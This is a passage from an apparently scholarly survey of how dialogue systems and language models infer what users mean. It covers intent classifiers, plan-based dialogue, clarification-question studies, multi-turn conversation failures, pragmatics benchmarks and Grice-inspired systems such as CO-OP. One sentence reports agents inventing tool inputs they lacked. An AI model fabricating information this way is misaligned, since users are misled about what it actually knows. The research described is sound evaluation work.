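Amazon's Alexa Skills Kit, a set of tools for outside developers, made the vocabulary familiar. The developer of an Alexa "skill" lists its intents and, for each one, gives sample sentences and defines the slots.

### What the label leaves out

Wallis points out that Alexa's "intents" are not intentions in the everyday sense, which distinguishes what people do on purpose from what they do by accident. They are not communicative intentions either. The system would give the traveller's words the same label if it had overheard her talking to her husband, because the label doesn't depend on whether she wants the system to recognise anything.

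The list of intents is fixed. If a user asks, "Will I make it if I take the ten o'clock?" and no developer foresaw such a question, the classifier can only assign a wrong label or none.

The label also does not represent what she believes. She may have forgotten the time difference and think any morning flight will do. To warn her, a system would have to attribute to her a belief that it does not share, as the adviser does in Pollack's example about the mail file. *Modelling Users, Intentions, and Structure in Spoken Dialog*, by Ludwig, Görz and Niemann, gives a similar case from a recorded conversation about rail freight, in which one person plans to fill a tanker with orange juice and the other replies that they need to get oranges to the factory first.

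Finally, the label doesn't include the reason for the request. Often the reason isn't needed, as when someone sets an alarm for six. But the traveller's reason determines which morning flights are useful to her, and what to offer if those have sold out.

### Cohen's case for plans

Philip Cohen, a founder of the plan-based approach, thought the field should return to it. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (Cohen, 2018) gives the example of a user who wants a table for four near a theatre. The system asks what time he would like to eat, and he replies, "what's the earliest time available?" The system says six, he says that is too early, and he agrees when it suggests seven. The user never supplies a time himself, so a system that waits for him to fill the slot can't follow the conversation. A system whose goal is to know when he wants to eat can accept any exchange that establishes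 the time. Simple slots also fail on answers such as "not before 7pm", which limit the value without giving it.

Cohen also wanted systems to check a user's plan for obstacles, as the Toronto railway clerk did. If someone asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing and the showing has sold out, the system should mention this and suggest another showing.

Cohen was equally critical of the neural chatbots of the time, which he thought imitated dialogue without taking part in it. One said it was a lawyer and then, when asked again in slightly different words, said it was a doctor. Someone who speaks to achieve something will try another way if the first attempt fails, but these programs were not trying to achieve anything.

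Cohen's proposal faced the two old objections to plan inference: it requires a lot of computation, and people's plans have to be described by hand. He hoped to collect the descriptions from crowdworkers and by mining text, but in 2018 this was still a research programme.

Ease of measurement probably mattered more. Anyone could run two classifiers on the same ATIS queries and see which was better. Cohen offered a prototype and some persuasive conversations, but no figures for how often the prototype understood real users. Labels were a reasonable choice for a company whose customers mainly wanted to check a balance or book a table, but label accuracy didn't show how well a system would serve the wedding guest.

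### Assistants that need no list

A language-model assistant has no list of intents and needs no description of people's plans. The model generates its reply from text that includes the remark about the wedding, so the remark can affect which flight it suggests. Developers describe in ordinary prose how they want the model to interpret requests, and use these descriptions in training.

The version of OpenAI's Model Spec from the end of 2025 tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, without overstepping. By default, the assistant should act on its best understanding of a request and state its assumptions where necessary. It should ask first when the harm from a wrong assumption would outweigh the inconvenience of a question. For longer tasks, the Spec also says the assistant should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the side effects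 it may cause and the points at which it must stop for approval.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, divides what a person wants into several parts. The immediate desire is the specific thing requested, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. Final goals are the aims behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. People also have unstated standards, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. The constitution warns against guessing too freely at what people "really" want, and tells Claude to ask when a request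 is genuinely ambiguous.

Both documents call for roughly what Cohen wanted, an assistant that serves the purpose behind a request. Neither gives a procedure for finding that purpose. Experiments are needed to determine how far the models behave as the documents describe.

### Grounding

People in conversation also check their interpretations of each other, which the psychologist Herbert Clark called grounding. If I tell you to meet me at the café by the station, you may say "Okay", ask "The one with the green door?", or answer "I'll bring the tickets." Even the last reply is evidence that you understood me, because it is a suitable next move and you raised no objection. If you then go to the wrong café, one of us will have to repair the misunderstanding.

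Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted such moves in two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI models, and in a third set where a person played the assistant. The models and the human assistants each asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while the models' users did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues present this as a threefold gap between people and models, but it does not show that models ask less often than a person would in the same job.

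Users corrected the models in 18% of their turns, but corrected human assistants in only 3%. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The three sets involved different tasks, so these comparisons are rough. In one set, the chance that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start but 30% when the turn before had signalled one.

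The same researchers built a test from 1,740 opening messages, which they chose with a program that predicts whether a user will later need to correct, clarify or follow up. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost perfectly when no clarifying question was needed, but they asked one in only about 2% of the cases that needed it. Some messages clearly need a question, such as "I need to remove a heart." Others are debatable, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", where the test also requires a question but a short list of common causes seems a good first answer.

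### Do models ask or assume?

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may have failed to detect an ambiguity, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous ones.

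Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect the ambiguity but don't indicate it. This is only partly convincing, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that applies the label too often will catch most of the ambiguous questions without being good at telling them from clear ones. All ten models were also old when the results appeared. Su and Cardie's explanation for why the models don't indicate ambiguity is still plausible. Training rewards the replies that human judges prefer, and judges tend to prefer an answer over a clarifying question.

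People don't always ask what an ambiguous instruction means either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person gave another instructions such as "that but on the other side". The people following instructions rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. They acted on a guess and sorted out any confusion later. Language models given the same conversations sometimes did ask. Guessing is often sensible when the person giving instructions is watching and can object at once.

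An agent that works alone for half an hour before delivering a report gives the user no such chance. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three agents that search the web and write long answers with citations. They first studied what three junior researchers had left out of their initial questions to such an agent. The researchers most often left out the scope, such as a period, place or population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then took questions from existing tests and removed the same kinds of detail or made them vaguer.

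When as much information as possible was removed from the questions, an agent running on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions. In 55% to 74% of runs, it gave no indication that anything was missing. In the rest, it stated an assumption and carried on. The other two agents, which run on smaller models trained specifically for research, asked for clarification in at most 2% of runs.

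The quality of the answers fell sharply. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4's average score dropped from 0.61 to 0.22, but its sources supported its claims about as often as before, so a reader would have had little warning. One full question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When Wen and colleagues left out the operation, one of the smaller agents wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood. Part of this loss was inevitable, because nobody could have guessed that the question involved tonsils, but a human expert could have asked what was causing the bleeding.

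Questions help when the user can answer them. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents vague descriptions of software problems and found that letting them interact with a user improved their results by up to 74%. But agents don't reliably ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents that lacked information a tool needed tended to make it up.

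Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when in doubt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to produce the missing information. They instead train the model with two rewards. One depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and the other on how much more probable the correct answer becomes once the user's reply is available.

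### Recovering from a wrong guess

Guessing would matter less if models dropped a wrong guess as soon as the user supplied better information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will say three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only twelve.

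Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message restored 95% of the original performance, so the loss came from splitting the instruction across turns rather than from rewording it. The models' best attempts were only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers.

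According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also found a large drop, using four of the same tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete instructions and 48.5% with the pieces. (They give the first figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91%.) But they attribute the drop to how the simulated user talks. When the model gives a wrong answer, this user adds the next fact without objecting, and the model may take that fact as confirming its answer.

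This is a good objection because, between people, carrying on without comment normally signals that all is well, and the simulated user breaks that convention of grounding. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, using guidelines drawn from earlier failures. One guideline was that a user who has not explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it. The rewrites raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%.

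But models also struggle when the user does object. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) describes a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes accordingly. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were written to impress a board.

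Lin and colleagues ran similar dialogues with two Gemini 2.5 models, changing only the order of the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of the tasks when the clarification came first and in 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can shape the whole structure of a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the tasks succeeded, which makes the exact numbers somewhat less certain.

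The models' own earlier replies seem to be a large part of the problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared final answers in 48 tasks with and without those replies in the conversation history. Removing them raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90%, and the much weaker Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. A third model also improved, but too little to rule out chance.

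More recent models are also less likely to repeat an answer that a new clue has just ruled out, at least in a test that involves watching videos. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so in 15% to 29% of cases, compared with 29% to 65% for 14 models with publicly available weights. The commercial models still moved to an answer that fitted all the clues only 39% to 62% of the time.

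Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out information that the model needs. Their argument doesn't fit Laban's tests, where the user has usually supplied every piece by the end and the same model succeeds if it gets them all at once. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide direct evidence against the argument in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small models to respond to instructions given in pieces the way the models already responded to complete ones, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Users can get some of the benefit without training by asking the assistant to summarize their requests and pasting the summary into a new chat.

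### The price of a question

Suppose the bank's customer tells an agent that can act on her account, "Cancel the gym payment." She may want to stop the payments for good or only skip this month's. The agent estimates from her past messages that there is an 80% chance she wants to stop them for good. If it wrongly ends the arrangement, she will lose her membership and pay £60 to rejoin. If it wrongly skips only one payment, she will have to deal with the next one, which is £10 worth of trouble. Answering a question would take £1 worth of her time. The expected cost of a guess is the chance that it is wrong times the cost of that mistake.

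| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ends the arrangement | 20% × £60 = £12 |
| Skips this month's payment | 80% × £10 = £8 |
| Asks which she means | £1 |

The agent should ask. If it had to guess, it should choose the *less* likely reading, because that mistake is easier to correct. Ending the arrangement without asking would make sense only if the chance of a mistake were below 1 in 60. Agents that use tools often face choices like this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that acting too early can cause mistakes that nobody can undo.

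The agent should not ask when guessing has a lower expected cost than the question. If the gym let former members rejoin free and a mistake caused her only £2 worth of trouble, ending the arrangement would have an expected cost of 40p, less than the £1 question. The agent should then act and tell her what it has done. It should also limit how many questions it asks, since ten at £1 each would cost more than the £8 guess. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users kept growing.

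The calculation also assumes that she is there to answer. If it is eleven at night and the payment goes out at midnight, the agent can skip this month's payment, tell her so, and ask about the rest in the morning.

The arithmetic is easy once the agent has two readings to compare. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the agents usually gave no sign of noticing a second reading.

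## How well language models recover implied meaning

A model that misses an implied meaning when it replies may still identify that meaning when asked. Researchers test this ability with short written scenes in which a speaker means more than she says. Scores have risen a lot since 2022, and the debate is now mostly about what they measure.

### Nate and the garbage

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) includes an item in which Nate is about to leave when his wife points to a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she might be trying to convey: that she wants him to take the garbage out, tell her his plans, bring friends home, or spend more time with the family. A model that stops at the literal meaning would choose the answer about his plans, while one that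 follows loose associations would choose the answer about friends or the one about family.

A correct choice shows that the model ranks the intended reading above three others. The test question includes the fact that Nate's wife is trying to convey something, which Nate has to notice for himself. The item also lists the possible meanings, whereas Nate has to find the right one without a list. Grice's critics say he never explained that step.

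Giving models a list of interpretations to choose from seems to help. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, tested five models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Every model did better, in every language, at choosing among four interpretations than at deciding whether a single statement followed from the scene, contradicted it or did neither, even though a guess had a one in four chance of being right on the first task and one in three on the second.

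### The first comparisons with people

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler test. In one exchange, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says that he has to work. The model is given one version that ends "which means no" and another that ends "which means yes", and it passes if it assigns the first a higher probability. On average, people interpreted 86.2% of 600 such exchanges correctly. Models trained only to predict text scored around 60%, while random guessing would score 50%.

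GPT-4 reached 81.8% accuracy when it had to answer yes or no outright, and 86.5% with five worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped with an exchange that models persistently got wrong. Someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it," which implies that yes, there is a bus.

Hu and colleagues compared models with 374 people on seven phenomena, including white lies, irony, metaphor and jokes. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came near the human level on some. Like people, it mostly erred by choosing literal readings. It did worst where a speaker breaks an expectation, and chose the right punchline for a joke only 55% of the time.

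### PILAPS

A much larger test appeared in November 2026. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) assembled 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, covering eight phenomena: coherence between sentences, deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, and implied answers to yes/no questions. In each language, 165 items are purpose-written scenes from the same collection Hu and colleagues used, and 718 are brief exchanges like Esther and Juan's. The other 60 come from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Cao and colleagues adapted the scenes and brief exchanges for Chinese readers instead of translating them word for word, because a literally translated idiom would test whether the model knows the idiom.

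Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best. In English, it averaged 97.5% on the purpose-written items and 86.4% on those drawn from dialogue, compared with averages of 73.6% and 54.8% across all eight models. In Chinese, the corresponding scores were 94.7% and 89.7% for Gemini, compared with averages of 69.3% and 53.4%.

These pairs of figures aren't directly comparable, because the purpose-written items cover seven phenomena and the television dialogue items only four. On the three that appear in both (humour, irony and flouted maxims), the average English score fell from 65.1% on the purpose-written items to 49.6% on the television dialogue, and every model did worse on the dialogue in both languages. The drop is therefore real, but smaller than the overall averages suggest.

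Ten native speakers of each language answered the 60 television items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Television items | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 66.0 | 78.3 | 41.7 |
| English irony | 85.0 | 95.0 | 54.4 |
| English maxims | 79.0 | 86.7 | 52.7 |
| Chinese humour | 66.5 | 85.0 | 42.3 |
| Chinese irony | 90.0 | 95.0 | 52.3 |
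| Chinese maxims | 91.0 | 90.0 | 49.0 |

Gemini scored higher than the human participants in five of the six comparisons. But the human sample was very small, with ten people per language, all from the University of Cambridge, and each row is based on only twenty items. Cao and colleagues treat the human scores as a rough description and leave them out of their statistical analysis.

Another problem with the humour rows is that the correct answer is whatever the scriptwriter wrote. In one item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, Daniel tells him to look on the bright side, and Jake asks what that is. The correct reply is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." A reader who prefers another line may still have understood the scene. The scripts may also have been in a model's training data. Cao and colleagues replaced the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make the source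 harder to recognise, but otherwise kept the original wording of the dialogue.

The results do not show the best that models could do in late 2026, because the strongest models of the time were not among the eight, and Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so that it would not interfere with their comparison of prompts. It is hard to say how much this lowered their scores. Gemini's English average over all the tasks fell from 93.5% to 93.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 91.8% when it asked for reasoning about the speaker's state of mind. The prompt about the speaker's state of mind raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 81.2% to 84.9%. Prompted reasoning may well be worse than reasoning a model has learned through training. The test also has little room to show that another model is better, since one already scores 97.5%.

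Models from English-speaking developers averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while those from Chinese developers averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese. Three Llama models accounted for nearly all of the first group's drop. Gemini, the fourth model in that group, scored less than a point lower in Chinese than in English.

When models were wrong, they had usually taken the speaker literally. For the irony from Chinese television, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors but only 15% of people's. Prompts about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal errors, but on the purpose-written items, many of the remaining errors were non-literal interpretations that were also wrong.

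### One question in several scenes

Some remarks have a usual implied meaning. "I am getting cold," for example, suggests a request almost anywhere. A model may therefore be able to answer questions about such remarks without knowing the scene. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing the stories that set the scene. For both people and models, accuracy fell most for irony and much less for indirect requests and metaphors.

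*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the scene. When a father sternly asks his daughter, who is playing a computer game, "Have you done your homework?", he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. Each item offers five readings, and the wrong ones would suit the question in some other scene, so a model can't identify the right reading from the question alone.

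On 400 difficult items chosen by Arai and Ren, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, with OpenAI's o3 the best, while human annotators averaged 88%. The selection exaggerates this gap. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and annotators tended to disagree about them, after discarding every item on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%. The small GPT-5 Nano improved from 41% to 73% with more careful instructions, so its first score largely reflected the prompt.

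The mistakes in DRInQ were often the reverse of those in PILAPS, because the models read too much into the scene. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. A model took it to mean that the younger one clearly couldn't manage. Arai and Ren conclude that models attribute ill will too readily and fix on single details. That may be so, but the kind of mistake a model makes also depends partly on the wrong answers available. Most of those in DRInQ are implied meanings borrowed from other scenes, and few are literal readings.

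### Taking an implicature back

Speakers can cancel conversational implicatures, which is the best-known feature Grice attributed to them. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses 271 items to test how models respond to such cancellations. In one item, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels this implication by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now. The researchers asked models whether the implied statement was true or false, before and after the second remark. A model should favour "true" at first and become less confident afterwards.

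On 144 exchanges written for research, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, recognised 81% of the implicatures, against 91% for people. On 50 exchanges from recorded telephone calls, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, against 78% for people, and the other models did worse than guessing. No model did well at both recognising an implicature and lowering its confidence once the implicature was cancelled. The best, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, did both in 76% of the written exchanges and 40% of the telephone ones, against 90% and 72% for people.

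Several models matched people's perfect score at inferring "not all" from remarks containing "some", but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every item right when the researchers removed the remarks and asked only about the inference. A model can answer correctly from background knowledge, such as that not all places charge a certain tax, without interpreting the remark.

The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks because people and models were scored differently. People rated how likely each implied statement was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an implicature as recognised if the ratings were, on average, higher than those people's usual ratings. Models had to rank "true" above "false". In one telephone call, a speaker says that they live close to the golf course, which supposedly implies that they play golf there. A careful reader could easily rate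 that as more likely than most statements on the list but still refuse to call it true, which would count as a success for a person but a failure for a model.

The figures for OpenAI's models are also imprecise, because the researchers could not access the models' probabilities and estimated each from ten answers. If all ten were "false" before Aya took her hint back, the estimate was already zero and couldn't fall, so the model failed the item. If all ten were "true", no supporting remark could raise the estimate. In the telephone items, GPT-5.4 (without the extra reasoning) adjusted correctly to only 32% of the cancelling remarks and 32% of the supporting ones, yet kept its answer in 96% of cases when the follow-up was irrelevant. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues infer that models maintain beliefs better than they change them, but estimating from ten answers could produce much of that pattern,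 at least for GPT-5.4.

### Warm soup

People draw some inferences of this type more readily than others. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "The soup is warm" only weakly suggests that it isn't hot. A model that interprets words as people do should therefore be more confident in the inference for some pairs of words than for others.

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 such pairs, each in 100 sentences. One method compared the probabilities a model gave to "The soup is not hot" and "The soup is hot" as continuations of "The soup is warm". The other asked the model what it could conclude. The results of the two methods correlated only weakly, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25, so using just one of them could have led to quite different conclusions about the same model.

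Several Qwen2 models scored almost perfectly when they had to choose between the two sentences, but they chose the implied reading for almost every pair, with none of the variation that people show. A listener who always concludes "not hot" from "warm" would score higher on this test than one who hesitates, despite being a worse listener. The order of the options may also explain the result. Cho's printed prompts list the implied reading as option 1, so a model biased towards answering "1" would also favour the implied reading.

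The probability method also has a flaw. People rarely write "The soup is warm. The soup is not hot," so a low probability may reflect that rarity more than how the model interprets "warm". Cho's models were old and small, the largest having seven billion parameters, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about methods than as a guide to current systems.

### Judging a reply and writing one

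A model that can pick out a good answer can't necessarily produce one. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared the two abilities in 14 models. Two of their tasks involve presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king, and a good reply points out that it doesn't. The third task involves drawing conclusions from premises, and none of the three tests implicature.

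On one set of German political questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers, but correctly judged more than 30% of answers. In a task about choosing between words such as "a" and "the", Qwen 3 14B did 56 percentage points better as a judge than as a writer. The newer commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but did 14 and 18 points worse as judges.

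The judges had an advantage on the political questions because their instructions stated the false assumption, while a model answering the question had to spot it unaided. Nate is in the same position as the answering model, since nobody tells him that his wife's question is a hint. Part of the gap between judging and writing may therefore exist because the judges were told about the problem and didn't have to notice it themselves.

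Success at judging items predicted success at writing answers only for some models and tasks. On one set of political questions, GPT-4o answered correctly 97% of the time when it judged the corresponding item correctly, and 3% of the time when it judged the item wrongly. LLaMA-8B answered correctly more often when it judged the item wrongly. A bank that chose its support assistant by a multiple-choice score would be assuming a lot about how the assistant replies to customers.

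### Recognition or association

When Nate's wife points at the garbage and the model picks the request, it may have recognised what she intends, or it may only have learned that people in stories who mention going out near a full garbage bag usually end up carrying it. Hu and colleagues note that writers seldom explain an indirect request but often go on to describe somebody complying with it. A model could therefore learn to connect the remark with the action that follows without representing the speaker as wanting anything.

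Some evidence supports this suspicion. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the sentences or even the words of the stories, their three best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. Apparently, a story's vocabulary was often enough to do the task. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, though they expected people to find them difficult.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested language models using only the probabilities they assigned to replies. The models were trained on at most 100 million words, a limit meant to bring their training closer to a child's experience. Each test compared two replies, only one of which followed Grice's maxims. If someone asks how you like your tea, for example, "With milk" is informative, but "In a cup" isn't. The best of these small models gave the reply that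 followed the maxims a higher probability 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on three trillion words or word pieces did so 79% of the time.

Eight children aged about six or seven had averaged roughly 86% on the 25 dialogues from which Askari and colleagues developed their larger set. The children scored perfectly on truthfulness and relevance. The larger model did better than the children on both maxims of Quantity, scoring 76% to their 58% on whether a reply was informative enough and 83% to their 78% on whether it avoided redundant information. So prediction accounts for a fair amount of sensitivity to the maxims.

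The better tests rule out particular shortcuts. Ruis and colleagues looked for words that would give away the yes or no and found no sign of any. In DRInQ, a model can't succeed just by learning one implied meaning for each question, but "sternly" and a computer game could still be enough to give away the right answer. Showing a model the scene and the answers without the question would test this. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the remark, which reveals whether a model is answering from general beliefs. In a cancellation test, the model must change its answer when the speaker adds something that cancels the implied meaning.

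A stronger test would change what the speaker knows and keep everything else the same. Suppose Nate's wife is calling from work and doesn't know that the bag is full. Her words are the same, but now she is only asking about his plans. A model that relies on the link between garbage and requests will mistake her question for a request. Goodman and Stuhlmüller did something similar with people when they varied how many of the letters Laura had opened. If a model passed many such tests in unfamiliar settings, it would be tracking the speaker's point of view in some form, and it would hardly matter that it had learned to do so by predicting text.

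Even this would show only that the model can work out what she wants. For Grice, she communicates this only if she also wants Nate to recognise that she wants it. Suppose she says nothing and leaves the bag against the front door, hoping he will pick it up without thinking about why it is there. Her wish is the same, but she hasn't asked him for anything. A model that recognises communicative intentions should be able to tell the two cases apart. Questions such as "What might she be trying to convey?" can't test this, because they presuppose that she is communicating.

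Failures, like successes, may not show how well a model infers intentions. Singh and colleagues describe a Tamil mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands and go. She is inviting them to stay and eat, but none of the five models understood this. Most English visitors wouldn't either, however good they are at inferring intentions. The models lacked local knowledge, as an English speaker would when a Malagasy man says that his mother is either in the house or at the market.

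Hu and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may rely on cues in the language without anything resembling an understanding of other minds, or they may have formed rough representations of what people believe and want, because these help predict what people will say and do next. Accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither requires the models to have intentions of their own.

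The doubt also applies to human subjects. If the statistics of language are enough to solve an item, a person who solves it hasn't shown that she thought about the speaker's mind. Hu and colleagues suggest that some human understanding of implied meaning may work without any representation of mental states. Most adults have heard "Are you going out?" used as a hint many times. Perrault and Allen expected efficient programs to go straight from "Can you …?" to a request, and people probably sometimes do the same.

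Separate evidence indicates that people can do more. In the experiment with the letters, participants adjusted their interpretation to what Laura had seen. Hu and colleagues also cite brain-imaging work in which understanding irony involved regions that are active when people reason about what others think. This evidence is weaker because activity in a region doesn't show how anyone solved a particular item.

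People may use short cuts all the time, so it would be unfair to demand that a model never use one. Grice required only that a hearer *could* work out the implicature. People and models should both be judged by whether their interpretation changes when the speaker's knowledge or purpose is unusual. Most multiple-choice items don't test this, because the speaker means what people in her situation usually mean.

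## The maxims as rules for what a system says, and how people interpret it

A system that has worked out what a user wants still has to decide what to say. Grice wrote his maxims to explain how hearers find unstated meanings, but they also read like instructions for speakers, and programmers have used them that way since the late 1970s.

### Correcting a false assumption

Suppose someone asks a university database which students failed a course called CIS500 in spring 1977, and the program replies, "Nil." She asks whether anyone failed it and gets "No." She asks how many people passed and gets "Zero." Every reply is true, but she doesn't learn that the university didn't offer the course that spring until she asks. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, calls this "stonewalling", and in 1978 he described a program, CO-OP, that avoids it.

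Kaplan started from a convention that people who ask questions leave more than one answer open. Anyone who asks whether Sandy passed an exam must think Sandy may have taken it, or they would already know that the answer was no. The question therefore reveals a belief, and a bare "No" seems to confirm it. Kaplan called such a belief a presumption, which he defined as following from every direct answer to the question except one. Here the exception is "No", because only "Yes" implies that Sandy took the exam. A cooperative speaker corrects the presumption if it is false.

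To find presumptions, CO-OP breaks a question into sets and the links between them. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" gives a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the search finds nobody, the program searches again for each of the nine shorter stretches of the chain, checking, for example, whether there are any students, any linguistics courses, or any students who got Fs. If the university teaches no linguistics, the program replies that it doesn't know of any linguistics courses, instead of answering "None."

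CO-OP gets all this from the grammar of the question, a dictionary and the database. Nobody has to write down what students want or how universities work, which was the most laborious part of plan inference. But the program detects a false assumption only if it shows up as an empty set, and it checks only when the answer is empty. If a student wrongly believes that she needs a linguistics course to graduate and asks which ones are still open, she will get an accurate list but no warning that she doesn't need the course.

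The problem has outlived the database programs. In Sieker and Zarrieß's tests, some language models also let false assumptions in political questions pass.

### Preventing a false conclusion

A true answer can also mislead somebody who has made no mistake. In *Preventing False Inferences*, Joshi, Webber and Weischedel give the example of a user who asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, and most associate professors have tenure, but Sam doesn't. If the system just answers "Yes", the user will probably assume that Sam has tenure. Aravind Joshi had proposed a rule that if what a speaker plans to say may imply something the speaker believes to be false, the speaker should add whatever is needed to block that inference. The system should therefore answer, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

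Joshi presented this as a revision of Grice's maxim of Quality, extending it beyond what speakers say to also cover what hearers will conclude. Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's Swiss bank account was truthful by Grice's standard but broke Joshi's rule.

To apply the rule, the system checks its planned answer against what people assume by default. If most things of one kind have a certain property, a listener told only that Sam is of that kind will assume that Sam has the property. When the records show otherwise, the system mentions the exception. Instructions can also lead to false assumptions. Suppose a new user of an email program has read all her messages and asks how to exit. Pressing the return key will work now, but if she learns only that, she will try it another day with messages still unread and find that it fails. A good answer specifies when the return key works and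 adds that typing QUIT always does.

Advice is harder because the system has to infer the user's goal, a task Joshi and colleagues left to other researchers' programs. For example, a student who is doing badly asks near the end of term whether he can drop a course. It is too late, so "No" is true. But he expects an expert to see why he is asking, and will take "No" to mean that there is nothing he can do. If he could finish the work after the end of term, the expert should tell him so.

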